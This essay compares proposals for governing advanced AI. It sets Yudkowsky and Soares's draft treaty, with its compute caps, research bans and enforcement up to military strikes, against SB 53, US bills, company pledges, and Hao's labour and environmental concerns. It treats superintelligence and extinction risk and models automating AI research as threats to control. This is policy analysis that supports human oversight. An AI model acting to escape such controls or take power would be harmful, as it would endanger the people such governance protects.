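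The treaty would still allow narrow AI, and the council could exempt projects such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests by a two-thirds vote, even above the 10²⁴ limit. But the treaty would also ban or supervise research into more efficient training, better AI chips, and forms of AI other than machine learning. The agency could interview people who used to do such research and monitor where they worked. Scher and colleagues think these measures might have to last for decades, until alignment researchers had built up years of success.

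### Enforcement, war and lost benefits

The chip limits don't work for long without the research ban, which may be the least popular part of the plan. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take 10²² a little over four years from now, and anybody with 16 unregistered H100s could train it in about two weeks.

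Ideas are much harder to detect than data centres. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers could keep track of them. That is plausible for people, but AI systems now do some of the research too. Scher and colleagues wrote that once a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would need to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them. In August 2026, Anthropic reported early signs that models were speeding up AI development. By Scher and colleagues' own reasoning, their plan may already be too lenient, because it leaves existing models running.

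Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the political will does not exist. They believe it would if leaders understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of extinction ought to be enough to make them act. This seems optimistic, because leaders can believe the estimate and still think the other side will cheat. Scher and colleagues would therefore begin with transparency and other steps to build trust. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against stopping at half-measures, because they think the situation is already out of hand.

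The treaty could also start a war. Its annotations credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, but note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares think the world, which has survived those four exceptions, would not survive one superintelligence, so their treaty has to allow an attack on a state that won't stop. Only members would promise not to retaliate, so a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty still could.

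Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a credible threat would rarely need to be carried out, and that a government would have no reason to build something it expected to kill its own people. But a government that refused to join probably doesn't expect this. Bombing its data centre makes sense to someone who is nearly certain that everyone will otherwise die. Someone who puts the risk at 10% has to compare it with the risk of nuclear war, and might reasonably prefer sanctions and sabotage even if they sometimes fail.

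The lost benefits are easier to overstate, because people would keep today's chatbots and could still get new medical systems. They would not get better general models, which might have cured diseases or made everyone richer. Scher and colleagues accept this loss, along with harm to industry and financial markets and the end of America's lead, because they think racing towards superintelligence would be even riskier. Humanity could recover from a delay but not from extinction, though patients could die waiting for a cure. The length of the halt therefore matters a great deal, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even five years might reduce the risk substantially.

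### What governments and companies have done

No government has adopted anything like this. California was the first American state to regulate developers of the largest models, with SB 53, which its governor signed in September 2025. According to Noetel's article in Pearls and Irritations, the law's main duties are to report safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and disclose safety protocols. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. The law makes secrecy harder, but a company can disclose a weak protocol and keep training.

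Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the bill closest to Yudkowsky and Soares's position. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026 would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. An American ban would also need foreign partners, since Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain only around six months before a Chinese company caught up.

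The Trump administration chose voluntary commitments, signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with companies on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards. After so many abandoned pledges, the deadlines are an improvement because outsiders can easily check whether a company has met them. But a company that hires its own auditor has more influence over the result than one that must admit a government inspector.

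On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, not an immediate halt. This resembles Scher and colleagues' gradual approach, since no country can agree to a limit it cannot check.

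Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and he would let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic could afford evaluators more easily than a start-up could. But the power to block training would apply to the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic, and the wait would give slower competitors time to catch up. A company would be unlikely to support such a rule only to protect its market. Yudkowsky and Soares have a different objection to Amodei's plan. They don't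 think 90 days is long enough to learn how to align a superintelligence.

Voters have done more to block construction than Congress has. On 3 November 2026 they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local measures across ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents worried about utility bills, water and air pollution. Hao wanted this kind of public pressure, but it may also move the problem elsewhere, since a company that loses a vote can build in another town. Chile's experience suggests that gains from protest may not last, either. Hao told Drilled that protests there led the government to set up a roundtable with residents and companies, but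 the government has since relaxed its rules on environmental review.

### Whether better pay or data rights would reduce extinction risk

Better pay for data workers would barely affect the risk of extinction. Doubling the wages of Sama's OpenAI team would have cost roughly $10,000 a month and would not have delayed GPT-4.

Paying for books would cost more, but the companies could afford that too. Licensing all 482,460 works in the Anthropic settlement would cost about $1.2 billion at the $2,500 that HarperCollins offered some authors for a three-year licence. That is 4% of the $30 billion Anthropic raised in February 2026. Companies also train models on problems that a computer can mark, which doesn't require novelists' permission.

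A right to withhold information could matter more than a right to be paid for it. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that people who produce information negotiate jointly over its use, including limits on what companies build with it and duties to report. Scientists or programmers could in principle withhold new work from any company that refused outside safety tests. But companies already have copies of most of what they need, and a few publishers willing to sell would weaken the boycott.

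Hao's preference for small systems would do the most to reduce extinction risk if they replaced large general models. Te Hiku's tool, for example, turns speech into text, and a plan to take over the world would not help with that task. The tool is almost certainly small enough that Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty would not restrict it.

### Whether a chip limit would help workers and towns

A data worker in Nairobi would gain nothing directly from a chip limit and might lose their job. Companies pay people to label text and compare answers mainly when they are developing new models, and the treaty would stop most of that development. Losing one contract with Meta led Sama to announce 1,108 layoffs. A halt would do more for people whose jobs the next models would take, such as translators and programmers, and a government could use part of the halt to write the labour rules that data workers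 need.

The effect on a town depends on where the chips go. With no bigger models to train, companies would have less reason to build enormous data centres, but existing chips could keep running, and cooling them would still take water or electricity. The draft treaty lets inspectors require a country to move its chips to fewer sites, which are easier to monitor. A town with one of those sites could face more demand on its aquifer even as the national total fell. The permits and water studies that the critics of Google in Hao's book wanted in Cerrillos would still be necessary.

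### Measures that serve both aims

Some rules, such as whistleblower protection, would help with both problems if lawmakers wrote them broadly enough. The draft treaty would cancel secrecy agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and it would offer asylum to those in danger. It covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, but only when they report violations or a serious risk of extinction. SB 53 mainly protects employees who work on critical safety risks. Neither would protect a labeller at Sama who reported traumatic work or unpaid wages. Extending protection to contractors who report labour abuses would cost little and help outsiders learn about both kinds of harm.

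Incident reporting has a similar gap. SB 53's reports concern catastrophic risks, so a company need not use them to disclose psychological injuries among moderators or a data centre that exceeds its water allowance. A wider system could record those events without treating them as being as serious as catastrophic risks. Regulators would then have a record of how a company responds to small failures, which would help them judge its claim that it can handle a large one.

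Outside audits work only if auditors have access to what they need to inspect. Fairwork could not visit Sama's offices or survey all its staff, and a safety auditor who sees only what a company selects will have the same difficulty. A legal right of access would help both labour and safety auditors, although the two kinds of audit would need different experts.

Liability is more useful for ordinary harm than for extinction. If Kenyan courts hold Meta responsible for its contractor's moderators, other companies will have a reason to check working conditions before they hire a contractor. Lawsuits over smaller AI accidents could also make companies more careful with later systems. But nobody could sue after an extinction, so the threat of damages cannot replace rules that apply before training.

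### Measures that conflict

The remedies conflict most sharply over efficiency. Hao told Drilled that before ChatGPT, researchers were finding ways to build powerful systems with little data, and she wants that work to resume because it would save energy and labour. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed treaty would restrict much of it, because a method that makes a small model cheaper to build can also make a dangerous one easier to hide. Exempting narrow systems would reduce the conflict, but many techniques for efficient training also work on general models.

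The two remedies also differ on openness. Hao wants companies to publish more about their models so that independent scientists can check them, and she blames OpenAI for spreading the idea that open research is dangerous. The treaty would let inspectors see the training data for medium-sized runs, normally in confidence, and would forbid researchers to publish banned methods. A government could partly meet both demands by making companies disclose where their data came from and how much water they used, while keeping the training methods secret.

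Hao's objection to computing thresholds is harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty. According to Shortform's *PDF Summary* of her book, she argues that OpenAI and its allies steered regulation towards models just larger than anything OpenAI had released, which left the harm from existing products outside the rules. Yudkowsky and Soares set their limit far lower, so it would cover OpenAI's next model. But their treaty would let companies keep running the models they already have, regardless of how the companies treated the people whose work went into them.

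A halt would also give a few governments power over which AI everyone else may build. Scher and colleagues admit that authorities could abuse the monitoring, but argue that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. Hao also worries about that concentration of power, but she regards the United States as an empire and would have good reason to distrust an agreement that let the United States and China decide what researchers in Nairobi or Santiago could study.
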